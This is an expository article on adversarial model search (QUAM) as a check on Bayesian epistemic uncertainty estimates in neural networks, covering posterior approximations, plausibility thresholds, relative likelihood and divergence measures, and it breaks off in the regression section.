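# Searching for plausible models that disagree, as a test of Bayesian uncertainty estimates

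## How Bayesian methods estimate a model's uncertainty, and what they can miss

Adversarial model search is a machine learning technique for checking whether confidence in a prediction is justified. Given a trained model and a new input, it looks for a second model that fits the training data about as well but makes a clearly different prediction for that input. If such a model exists, the training data are not enough to determine the prediction. The technique grew out of Bayesian statistics, which represents uncertainty about a model as a probability distribution over all the models that might be right. Nobody can compute that distribution in full for neural networks, so practitioners estimate the uncertainty from a small number of networks, which may be far more alike than they need to be to fit the data.

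### The posterior and the model average

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Ordinary training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the network's outputs match the training examples, which produces a single setting of the weights. A network that sorts images into classes outputs a probability for each class, but an output of 0.99 is not a reliable measure of how sure one should be. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates why. A network trained on data from one region also produces outputs far outside that region, where it can give a class probability 1 even though no training example is nearby. Other networks might fit the same examples and give different outputs there, but the output of one network doesn't show whether they would.

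The Bayesian approach keeps those other networks in play. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution $p(w)$ over the weights $w$ before any data come in, usually a plain bell curve around zero for each weight. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the outcomes in the training data $\mathcal{D}$, so it is high for a network that fits well. Bayes' rule combines the two:

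$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

The result is the posterior, the probability distribution over the model's parameters after seeing the training data. The denominator $p(\mathcal{D})$ is a constant that makes the distribution add up to one. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible setting of the weights, which is infeasible for a large network. Comparing two networks is much easier, because the constant cancels in the ratio of their posterior values.

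To predict the outcome $y$ for a new input $x$, the Bayesian approach asks every possible network for its prediction and weights each answer by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\,dw$$

This is the Bayesian model average. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a sum over a few networks, or a few hundred, and the quality of the approximation depends on which networks they use.

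### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is partly random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because nobody knows which model is right (epistemic uncertainty). Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the outcome under a given model. For example, a model of a fair coin gives each side a probability of one half, and more tosses will not change that. More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty.

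Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, explain the difference with the example of an early epidemic. A forecaster wants to predict the number of infected people on a later date but doesn't know the infection rate, and several rates fit the early counts. To put numbers on it, suppose there are ten cases at first and the reports are compatible with daily growth of either 8% or 12%. After a week the two rates imply about 17 and 22 cases, a gap that patchy testing could easily hide. After sixty days they imply about 1,000 and 9,000. Each future date is a test point, a new input at which one examines the prediction and its uncertainty. The same two models nearly agree at one test point and differ widely at another, so epistemic uncertainty is a property of a particular prediction, not of the model as a whole. Four weeks of counts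 would probably tell the two rates apart, since by then they imply 86 and 239 cases. Some uncertainty would remain even then, because whom an infected person meets is a matter of chance.

A forecaster who has already settled on 8% will want to know how much other plausible rates differ from it. The 8% model is then the reference model, the one whose uncertainty the forecaster wants to estimate. A forecaster who has not yet chosen a rate can use the Bayesian model average as the reference model and compare every plausible rate with it.

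### Where the models come from

With one unknown rate, the forecaster can try every value. A modern network has millions of weights or more, and its posterior has many separate peaks, called modes, where the density is higher than in the surrounding parameter space. So every practical method picks some networks to represent all the rest.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different shuffling of the data. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) presented this method as an alternative to Bayesian methods. They recommended five networks by default and averaged their predictions with equal weights. Each network settles near one mode, so an ensemble of five represents at most five modes and leaves out the regions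 around them.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. At prediction time it switches off a random selection of the network's units and records the output, then repeats this many times with new selections and averages the outputs. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this procedure samples from an approximation to a posterior, but every sample is the same network with some units switched off.

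The Laplace approximation also begins with one trained network. It treats the posterior as a single bell-shaped distribution centred on that network's weights, sets the width by how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change, and samples more networks from this distribution. It therefore misses any other peaks in the posterior.

Stochastic-gradient sampling modifies training so that the network keeps changing instead of settling on one solution. Each step uses a small batch of the data, as in ordinary training, but adds random noise, and the method saves some of the networks it passes through. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, name two sources of bias: most versions omit a correction step that would reject bad moves, and the randomness of the batches distorts the distribution the networks are drawn from. The method can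 also get stuck around one mode.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior density. It computes every step from the entire training set, then accepts or rejects the particle's final position. Given unlimited time, HMC samples from the exact posterior, so researchers use it as the standard for judging the other methods. But it requires so much computation that Schweighofer and colleagues needed about 14 hours on 36 processor cores to run it on a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs.

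Izmailov and colleagues tried this on a realistic network, a 20-layer image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used 512 of Google's specialised processors to run three chains (a chain is one continuous run of the sampler) and kept 240 networks from each. Each network took about 70,000 steps to produce, and the whole run used as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. On the normal test photographs, about 91% of the predicted probabilities passed the usual check that separate chains are sampling the same distribution, a better result than many had expected. Some of the weights failed that check badly, so the chains were in different parts of parameter space, but this made little difference to the predictions for most test photographs.

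It made more difference on corrupted photographs. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) tested the networks from that same run on such images in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* All three chains predicted the same class for 90% of the normal test images, but for fewer than 60% under some kinds of corruption. Small samples do not explain the drop, because artificial chains made by resampling networks from a single real chain gave matching predictions for more than 94% of the images in every condition. A fourth chain would therefore probably have added predictions that the first three lacked. This is one network on one dataset, but the chains disagreed more on unfamiliar inputs, where people most want reliable uncertainty estimates.

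Sampling has become much faster since then. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, report that when each chain starts from a network that ordinary training has already produced, sampling takes roughly as long as that training did, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) describes the same practice, under the name "Bayesian deep ensembles", as a way of coping with many modes. The old complaint that sampling is too slow no longer holds at the scale of the successes Sommer and Rügamer collect, which include image classifiers with 11 to 73 million parameters and a language model in which the sampler varied 218 million of 8 billion parameters.

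Coverage is still a concern. Sommer and Rügamer concede that no one can guarantee convergence in a large network on a realistic budget, and that sampling billions of parameters is infeasible for most practitioners. They also note that in so many dimensions a chain stays in one region. A chain that starts from a trained network will therefore explore the region around that network.

Schweighofer and colleagues trace the problem to where training leads. Nearly all these methods rely on gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. It starts with the input features that correlate most strongly with the right answer. Those features create a wide basin in the error surface, and weights from most starting points end up in it, so separately trained networks can rely on the same features. Training may almost never find a network that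 uses other features, even if that network would fit the data just as well. If this account is right, enlarging an ensemble from five networks to fifty may add little, because most of the new networks would land in the same basin.

Even a perfect sampler could miss important disagreements, because it draws networks in proportion to their plausibility, regardless of the test point. If a region holds 1% of the posterior and its networks flatly contradict all the others about one input, five random draws would miss that region about 95% of the time. Yet the region could account for much of the epistemic uncertainty at that input, because a model's contribution depends on both its plausibility and the size of its disagreement.

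### Looking for the model that disagrees

Adversarial model search looks deliberately for a plausible model that disagrees, rather than relying on luck to find one. Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier that has learned to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs and is then given a photograph of a lion. If the classifier outputs "cat" with high probability, five more networks from an ensemble might do the same, and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be close to zero. The search starts from the classifier's own weights and changes them to raise the probability of "dog" for this photograph, while keeping the fit to the training photographs nearly constant. It succeeds because the lion has features that occur in cats and in dogs, and the training photographs don't determine which of those features should decide the label. The search therefore finds a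 model that fits the training photographs equally well but outputs "dog", which shows that the near-zero estimate was too low.

For an ordinary photograph of a dog, the same search finds models that still output "dog". This is expected, because weights that classify a typical dog as a cat would tend to misclassify the dogs in the training set too.

The second classifier in the lion case is an adversarial model, meaning one that is about as plausible as the reference model but makes a very different prediction at a given input. Schweighofer and colleagues compare it to the defence in a trial, which can leave the judges uncertain without proving what happened, by offering another account that fits the evidence as well as the prosecutor's.

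Adversarial model search can be confused with adversarial examples, an older and better-known idea. An adversarial example is an altered input, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice, that makes a network misclassify it. Adversarial model search instead keeps the input fixed and changes the network. Adversarial training is also different, because it adds adversarial examples to the training data to make a network more robust. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues included adversarial training as an optional step in their original method for deep ensembles, which adds to the confusion because work on uncertainty already used the word "adversarial" in its older sense.

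Kajetan Schweighofer, Lukas Aichberger, Mykyta Ielanskyi, Günter Klambauer and Sepp Hochreiter, all at Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria, introduced the term in 2023 and presented the work that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. They designed their method, Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models (QUAM), to address the underestimation of epistemic uncertainty in fields such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, where a single prediction can have large consequences. They also designed it for organisations that, increasingly, use models someone else trained and want to know how far to trust a given network on a particular case. A deep ensemble does not answer this directly, because it replaces the network with an average of several. QUAM takes the finished network as its reference model and can examine it even if its developers never considered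 uncertainty, but it needs training data to check how well the alternative models fit. It also has to run a new search for every test point, whereas an ensemble, once trained, can be used for all of them.

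## When an alternative model counts as plausible

A second classifier that labels the lion "dog" casts no doubt on the first if it fits the training photographs badly. The search therefore needs a rule for how good an alternative has to be. Schweighofer and colleagues build one into their formal definition of an adversarial model. Take a test point $x$, a reference model with weights $w$, and the same network with different weights $\tilde{w}$. Choose a slack $\gamma > 0$, a threshold $\Lambda > 0$, and a divergence $D$, which is a number saying how far apart two predicted probability distributions are. The network with weights $\tilde{w}$ is a $(\gamma, \Lambda)$-adversarial model if both of these inequalities hold:

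$$\left|\log p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) - \log p(\tilde{w} \mid \mathcal{D})\right| \le \gamma$$

$$D\big(p(y \mid x, w),\, p(y \mid x, \tilde{w})\big) \ge \Lambda$$

The upper inequality requires the two posterior densities to be close, and the lower one requires the two predictions at $x$ to be far apart. The logarithms are natural, so the gap is in nats. A gap of $\gamma$ nats means that one density is $e^{\gamma}$ times the other, or about 2.7 times for a gap of one nat. By Bayes' rule, the gap is the difference in log likelihood plus the difference in log prior, so a higher prior density for the alternative's weights can offset a slightly worse fit.

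The absolute value bounds the gap in both directions, which excludes any model that beats the reference by more than $\gamma$. The search that Schweighofer and colleagues run has only a one-sided bound. It looks for a change $\delta$ to the weights that satisfies

$$\log p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) - \log p(w + \delta \mid \mathcal{D}) \le \gamma,$$

so it can return a model that fails the definition by being too good. This does no harm, because a rival with a higher posterior density is an even stronger reason to doubt the reference model. Such cases should also be uncommon when the reference is well trained, because it then sits near a local peak with little room above it.

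The definition assumes that the reference is a single setting of the weights. The Bayesian model average averages over many settings, so it has no posterior density to compare with. Anyone who uses it as the reference needs another benchmark for plausibility, such as the best-fitting network.

### The slack on the average loss

Schweighofer and colleagues' search algorithm checks the training loss instead of the posterior. For a classifier, the loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. An alternative passes if its mean loss over the training set exceeds the reference model's by at most $\gamma$. The prior is not part of this check and enters only through weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero during the search.

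Using a mean changes the size of the slack enormously. The log likelihood of the training data is a sum over all the examples, so a gap in the mean loss has to be multiplied by their number. One of the datasets in the experiments is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. A slack of 0.01 on its mean loss is

$$0.01 \times 60{,}000 = 600 \text{ nats},$$

which is a likelihood ratio of $e^{-600}$, or about $10^{-261}$. Under a flat prior, a Bayesian would regard the alternative as hopeless.

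The same gap of 600 nats looks negligible to someone who trains networks. If every image contributes equally, the probability of the correct label drops by 1%, for example from 0.95 to 0.94. The gap could also come from a small number of images. Moving one image from a probability of 0.99 for the correct label to 0.01 lowers the log-likelihood by 4.6 nats, so 600 nats equals about 130 such reversals, or 0.2% of the training set. Accuracy is therefore a weak check on plausibility. Schweighofer and colleagues examined ten adversarial models that did about as well on validation images as the members of a deep ensemble, but models with similar accuracy can be hundreds of nats apart.

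A slack on the mean loss is also hard to interpret without the number of examples, because the same slack allows a larger difference in total loss on a larger dataset. Schweighofer and colleagues use a toy problem with 63 training points, where a slack of 0.01 is 0.63 nats in total and the alternative is about half as likely as the reference. On ImageNet, the photograph collection in their largest experiments, the same slack is 12,800 nats over about 1.28 million training images.

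Such a small gap is hard to measure. Schweighofer and colleagues compute the reference model's loss once on the full training set but estimate the alternative's loss from a random mini-batch at each step. They acknowledge that a model can meet the bound on the batch but violate it on the full set. If a batch holds 128 images whose losses have a standard deviation of 0.2, the batch average has a standard error of about 0.018, nearly twice the slack in the example. One more pass over the training data would show whether the final model meets the bound.

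The 0.01 above is an illustration. For the ImageNet experiments, Schweighofer and colleagues report the learning rate, the penalty schedule, the number of update steps and the temperature (a number that sets how steeply a model's weight in the final estimate falls as its fit worsens), but not the slack. They may not have needed to tune it, because the slack is a constant term in the sum that the search minimises, so changing it does not alter the direction of any step. The slack only determines which of the models found along the way qualifies as the adversarial model, whereas the uncertainty estimates in the experiments use all of them, weighted by fit. The missing value therefore does little to undermine the benchmark scores. It matters more for the claim that a particular model explains the training data equally well, because a reader cannot tell how large a difference in fit, in nats,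 that claim allows.

### Density and probability mass

Restating the slack in total nats would fix the unit, but the definition would still compare posterior densities, which are the heights of the posterior at single points. The Bayesian model average weights predictions by probability mass, which is density multiplied by volume. With millions of parameters, a region can have high density but so little volume that it has almost no mass.

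A Gaussian posterior with $d$ parameters shows how. Let $z_i$ be a network's distance from the peak along the $i$-th axis of the bell, in standard deviations. The log density at that network lies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_d^2\right)$$

below the log density at the peak. For a random draw from the posterior each $z_i^2$ averages one, so the draw lies about $d/2$ nats down, give or take $\sqrt{d/2}$. With two parameters, 63% of draws fall within one nat of the peak. With 100 parameters the average gap is 50 nats, and the chance of a draw within one nat is around $10^{-65}$. The density is still highest at the peak, but there is almost no volume near it.

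In the ImageNet experiments the search varied only the network's last layer, which has 1.3 million parameters. If the posterior over that layer were Gaussian, the log density of a typical draw would be about 650,000 nats below the peak. The threshold of 12,800 nats, which looked far too generous as a likelihood ratio, would then be far too strict, because it would exclude practically every network that an exact sampler could produce. The threshold is probably somewhere between these extremes. The training data hardly constrain some directions in weight space, and in those directions a typical draw loses density under the prior without fitting any worse. The expected loss of fit is about half the number of directions that the data do constrain, which may be far below 1.3 million. Even so, being close to the peak does not make a network typical of the posterior. Ordinary training moves networks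 toward peaks, so the definition compares one unusually good fit with another.

A peak's height also doesn't indicate its width. Suppose two peaks are equally high, but one is half as wide as the other in each of 100 directions. The narrow peak then holds $2^{-100}$ times as much mass, which is less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth. A network at the top of the narrow peak satisfies the plausibility condition even with no slack, yet contributes almost nothing to the Bayesian model average. Conversely, if the wider peak were 60 nats lower than the narrow one, a condition with less than 60 nats of slack would exclude it, even though it would still hold about 11,000 times as much mass.

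This weakens the inference from the lion example. Finding a network that fits the photographs and outputs "dog" proves that the photographs are consistent with another answer. It does not prove that an estimate near zero was too low as an approximation to the exact Bayesian quantity. For that, the networks that output "dog" must hold a fair share of the posterior, which a single network cannot establish. The path of the search provides some evidence about that share. Schweighofer and colleagues keep the intermediate models partly because they indicate how easily the search reaches strong disagreement. A region that gradient steps reach quickly is less likely to be a very narrow peak, although the speed of the search does not measure the region's volume.

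Another defect of density is that it depends on how one writes the model down. Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. We can describe the coin by its probability of heads $\theta$ or by the log odds, $\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$. With a uniform prior on $\theta$, the posterior density is proportional to $\theta^6(1-\theta)^4$ and peaks at $\theta = 0.6$. On the log-odds scale, the same posterior has a density proportional to $\theta^7(1-\theta)^5$, which peaks at $\theta = 0.58$, because the change of scale stretches some regions and squeezes others. The log density at $\theta = 0.99$ is lower than at $\theta = 0.6$ by 11.8 nats on the first scale and 14.9 on the second. With a slack of 13 nats from $\theta = 0.6$, a coin with $\theta = 0.99$ would therefore count as plausible on the first scale but not on the second.

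The log posterior can also differ by several nats between two neural networks that compute the same function. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Doubling every weight into such a unit and halving every weight out of it leaves the network's predictions the same, but a bell-shaped prior generally gives the new weights a different density.

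### Relative likelihood

The likelihood avoids both of these difficulties, because the probability of the observed data under a given model is the same however one labels or scales its parameters. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, define plausibility with it directly. The relative likelihood of a model is its likelihood divided by that of the best-fitting model in the class:

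$$r(w) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)}{\max_{w'} p(\mathcal{D} \mid w')}$$

$r(w)$ runs from 0 to 1, and a model counts as plausible if $r(w) \ge \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a chosen cut-off. The rule needs no prior, which Löhr and colleagues consider an advantage, since nobody has a good way to choose a meaningful prior over the weights of a large network. The drawback is that the rule doesn't take into account whether a model is simple or otherwise credible before the data come in.

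The cut-off is a slack in another form. When the reference is the best-fitting model, $r(w) \ge \alpha$ means that the alternative's summed log likelihood is at most $\log(1/\alpha)$ nats lower. A cut-off of 0.9 allows 0.105 nats, while the 600 nats of the MNIST example correspond to a cut-off of $e^{-600}$. Lowering the cut-off can only add models, as Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, point out, so the range of plausible predictions at any test point stays the same or widens. (Collections of nearly best-fitting models are known as Rashomon sets, and sets of probability distributions, such as the predictions those models make, as credal sets.)

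Löhr and colleagues illustrate the choice of cut-off with six heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. The best-fitting value of $\theta$ is 0.6, and the relative likelihood of the true value is

$$r(0.5) = \frac{0.5^{10}}{0.6^6 \times 0.4^4} \approx 0.82.$$

The model that produced the data can fit clearly worse than the best-fitting model, so a strict cut-off can exclude it. At a cut-off of 0.9, the plausible values run from 0.53 to 0.67 and exclude the true value of 0.5. At 0.8, they run from 0.49 to 0.70 and include it. A fair coin gives either four or six heads in 41% of such experiments, so this kind of miss is common. At the 0.9 cut-off, 0.5 stays in the plausible range only if the result is exactly five heads, which happens a quarter of the time.

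The coin also shows that with a fixed slack on the mean loss, the plausible range stops shrinking as data accumulate, although more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty. For ten tosses, a mean slack of 0.01 is 0.1 nats in total, close to the 0.9 cut-off. If 1,000 tosses yield 600 heads, the 0.9 cut-off leaves only values between 0.593 and 0.607. The mean slack of 0.01 still allows everything from 0.53 to 0.67, including $\theta = 0.55$, whose relative likelihood has fallen to 0.006. To keep the range shrinking, one has to set the mean slack to a fixed total slack divided by the number of examples.

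### From a cut-off to a confidence region

A cut-off of 0.9 or 0.8 is arbitrary until something ties it to how often the plausible set contains the truth. For ordinary statistical models, a theorem that Samuel Wilks published in 1938 does this. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, use it to interpret the set of models above the cut-off as a confidence region, meaning a set built by a procedure that captures the true model in a known share of repeated experiments. Under certain regularity conditions, as the number of examples grows,

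$$-2 \log r(w^*) \;\to\; \chi^2_d,$$

where $w^*$ stands for the true parameters, $d$ is their number, and $\chi^2_d$ is the distribution of a sum of $d$ squared independent standard normal variables. The reason is that the log likelihood near its maximum is almost a parabola when data are plentiful, and the error in the best-fitting parameters is almost Gaussian. The gap between the best fit and the truth is then half a sum of squares, one for each parameter.

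To capture the truth in 95% of experiments, the cut-off should be $\alpha = e^{-q/2}$, where $q$ is the 95th percentile of the $\chi^2_d$ distribution. For a single parameter, $q$ is 3.84 and the cut-off is 0.147, which gives the coin a plausible range of 0.30 to 0.85. By the same calculation, a cut-off of 0.9 gives a confidence level of only 35%. These figures are approximations for large samples. With ten tosses of a fair coin, the 0.147 cut-off keeps the true value in only 89% of experiments, because 0.5 falls just outside the plausible range when there are two or eight heads.

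The right cut-off for the likelihood ratio depends heavily on the number of parameters. It is 0.05 for two parameters and about $10^{-27}$ for 100, which is a slack of 62 nats in log-likelihood. For 1.3 million parameters the slack would be roughly 651,000 nats, close to the $d/2$ gap of the Gaussian posterior and for the same reason. So a very small likelihood ratio does not by itself show that a model with many parameters is implausible.

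This calculation isn't valid for a typical neural network. The theorem assumes that the true parameters are unique and that moving away from them in any direction makes the fit measurably worse. Reordering the units of a hidden layer leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of ten units has 3.6 million equivalent arrangements. Keeping only one arrangement could solve this problem, since the copies are usually separate points. The doubling and halving of weights is a worse problem because it produces a continuous line of settings with the same likelihood. If a unit contributes nothing to the output, its incoming weights can take any value. The likelihood surface then has ridges and flat areas where the theorem requires a single rounded peak, and a flat direction does not contribute a squared normal variable to the sum. Counting the weights therefore gives the wrong $d$, and around redundant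 units the limiting distribution may not be $\chi^2$ for any $d$.

The theorem also assumes that the number of examples grows while the number of parameters stays fixed. The ImageNet classifier that Schweighofer and colleagues examined has 21.5 million weights, or about 17 for every training image. Its last layer alone has roughly one parameter per image. With this many parameters per example, the error in the fitted parameters may not be small enough for the parabola to be a good approximation.

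The best-fitting model is also hard to define for a neural network. A large enough network can fit every training label almost perfectly, including the wrong ones, and can keep increasing the likelihood by making its weights larger without ever reaching a maximum. Suppose a sensible classifier has a mean loss of 0.02 on 60,000 images. Its relative likelihood against a network with nearly zero loss is $e^{-1200}$, so a strict cut-off would reject it in favour of a network that has memorised the labels. In practice, Löhr and colleagues train one network with settings known to work well and treat it as the best fit. This gives a usable benchmark, but the relative likelihood is then no longer the ratio in Wilks's theorem, and it can exceed 1 if the search finds a better fit. A cut-off for neural networks is therefore a convention about how much worse a fit to accept, and it has no known confidence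 level.

One way to recover a manageable number of parameters is to stop judging whole networks. In their 2026 work on risk-averse decisions, Löhr and colleagues ask which class probabilities are plausible at a single test point, given the training examples that resemble it. Each training example gets a weight between 0 and 1 according to how close it is to the test point in the trained network's internal features. The sum of these weights, $e(x)$, is the amount of evidence, and the weighted class frequencies form a local best estimate $\hat{p}$. A distribution $p$ passes the cut-off if

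$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{p} \,\|\, p) \le \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{e(x)},$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The division by the evidence is the conversion from a total to a mean that a fixed mean slack leaves out. Suppose the local estimate for "cat" is 0.95 and the cut-off is 0.15. With evidence worth 100 examples, the probability of "cat" can go down to about 0.90. With evidence worth two, it can go down to 0.30.

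This calculation has one fewer free parameter than there are classes, and its estimates tighten as relevant data accumulate. But it measures resemblance using a single trained network. If that network relies on features that make the lion look like the training cats, the method will count those cats as strong evidence for "cat", and it cannot account for other networks that would have learned different features.

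## How disagreement with the reference model is measured

The definition of an adversarial model does not specify which divergence $D$ to use between its prediction and the reference model's. Schweighofer and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence because it appears as the epistemic part when one splits a prediction's total uncertainty in two.

### Splitting total uncertainty

If a model gives an outcome probability $p$, the surprisal of that outcome is $-\log p$. An outcome with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and one with probability 0.05 has a surprisal of 3.0 nats. The entropy of a prediction $p$ is the average surprisal when outcomes occur with the probabilities in $p$. The cross-entropy of $p$ and $q$ is the average surprisal for someone who predicts with $q$ while outcomes occur with the probabilities in $p$:

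$$H[p] = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y), \qquad \mathrm{CE}[p,q] = -\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)$$

The KL divergence is the difference between them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{CE}[p,q] - H[p] = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero if the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise.

Let $p_{\tilde w}$ be the prediction at the test point from a network with weights $\tilde w$, let $\bar p$ be the prediction of the Bayesian model average, and let $\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}$ stand for an average over the posterior. With the model average as the reference, total uncertainty is the entropy of $\bar p$. Since $\bar p(y)$ is itself the average of $p_{\tilde w}(y)$, one can substitute that average in front of the logarithm:

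$$H[\bar p] = -\sum_y \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}[p_{\tilde w}(y)]\log \bar p(y) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\,\mathrm{CE}[p_{\tilde w}, \bar p] = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w} H[p_{\tilde w}] + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\mathrm{KL}(p_{\tilde w} \,\|\, \bar p)$$

The average entropy of the individual models is the aleatoric part. Their average KL divergence from $\bar p$ is the epistemic part, and it equals the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which is the average amount by which learning one reduces the entropy of the other. Mutual information is defined as the average logarithm of the joint probability of a label and a set of weights divided by the product of their separate probabilities. The joint probability is $p_{\tilde w}(y)$ times the posterior of $\tilde w$, and the product is $\bar p(y)$ times the same posterior. The posterior therefore cancels and leaves $\log\big(p_{\tilde w}(y)/\bar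 p(y)\big)$, whose average is the expected KL divergence.

Someone who already has a network with weights $w$ needs a different split. Ideally they would compute the divergence from $p_w$ to the prediction of the true model, but nobody knows the true model. The posterior gives the probability that each candidate is the true one, so Schweighofer and colleagues average over the candidates:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\,\mathrm{CE}[p_w, p_{\tilde w}] = H[p_w] + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, p_{\tilde w})$$

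The aleatoric part is now the entropy of the given network alone. The epistemic part is the expected KL divergence from that network to the candidates.

For a user who has not yet chosen a model, the mutual information measures how much the plausible models disagree. Once the user has a particular network, the expected divergence from it measures how far it may be from the truth. Suppose that networks with 99% of the posterior probability predict (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for three classes, and networks with the remaining 1% predict (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). The mutual information is only 0.024 nats, because a network drawn from the posterior will almost certainly agree with the rest. The expected divergence is about the same, 0.025 nats, from a network in the majority, but 2.43 nats from one in the minority. The mutual information doesn't depend on which network a user has, so a user who had downloaded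 a minority network could not learn this from it.

### KL and its alternatives

The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is large if $q$ gives a low probability to an outcome that is likely under $p$, and infinite if $q$ rules out an outcome that is possible under $p$. For $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, the roles of $p$ and $q$ are swapped.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes both features by comparing each prediction with their midpoint $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$:

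$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

It is symmetric and cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. It is also the mutual information for two models with equal weights. Total variation is simpler still:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_y |p(y) - q(y)|$$

The total variation distance between the two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outcomes. It ranges from 0 to 1.

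Comparing two alternatives with a reference model that predicts (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) shows how much the choice of measure matters. One alternative favours a different class, and the other favours the same class with more confidence. The KL and Jensen–Shannon values are in nats.

| Alternative | KL, reference to alternative | KL, alternative to reference | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
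| Contradicting: (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 2.46 | 2.46 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| More confident: (0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005) | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The contradicting model scores highest by a wide margin in all four columns, but a threshold $\Lambda$ of 0.3 nats on the KL divergence from the reference would also admit the more confident model, which picks the same class as the reference. This is not simply a flaw in KL, because if the reference model is right, one of the other two classes occurs one time in ten, and the more confident model then incurs a surprisal of 7.6 nats. Its overconfidence could be harmful, although it gives no reason to doubt the label.

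The trouble is that KL keeps growing as the alternative becomes more confident. If the alternative predicts $(1-2\varepsilon, \varepsilon, \varepsilon)$, the divergence from the reference is

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{1-2\varepsilon} + 0.1\log\frac{0.05}{\varepsilon},$$

and the last term goes to infinity as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Each tenfold reduction in $\varepsilon$ adds 0.23 nats, so at an $\varepsilon$ of about $4 \times 10^{-13}$ the divergence exceeds the 2.46 nats of the contradicting model. However small $\varepsilon$ becomes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays below 0.04 and the total variation never passes 0.10. The KL divergence in the other direction, from alternative to reference, stays below $-\log 0.9$, or 0.11 nats.

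When Schweighofer and colleagues maximised the KL divergence directly, separate searches led to similar solutions, and often the only change was a higher probability for the class that was already most likely. The formula suggests why. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. Gradient ascent on the KL divergence changes each score in proportion to the alternative's probability for that class minus the reference's, so it amplifies any existing difference. At the start the two networks are identical and this gradient is zero, so the first difference has to come from the training loss, which usually rewards higher confidence. The search can then increase the divergence in the same direction without worsening the fit to the training data. Schweighofer and colleagues avoided the problem by running a separate search for each class. The KL divergence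 also has no upper limit, so a few rare models with huge divergences can dominate a sampled estimate.

### Predicting a number

In regression a network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which define a bell curve over possible outcomes. The entropy of this Gaussian distribution is

$$H = \tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2) = \tfrac12\log\sigma^2 + \tfrac12\log 2\pi + \tfrac12.$$

The appendix to Schweighofer and colleagues' paper has $\log 2\pi$ where it should have $\tfrac12\log 2\pi$, so its formula gives an entropy 0.92 nats too high. The excess is the same for every prediction, so it does not change comparisons between test points, and the epistemic part is unaffected. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) point out in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that the entropy of a continuous outcome can be negative. With $\sigma = 0.1$ it is −0.88 nats, so an entropy of zero does not mean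 that no randomness is left.

The KL divergence from a Gaussian reference to an alternative with mean $\tilde\mu$ and standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$ is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \tfrac12.$$

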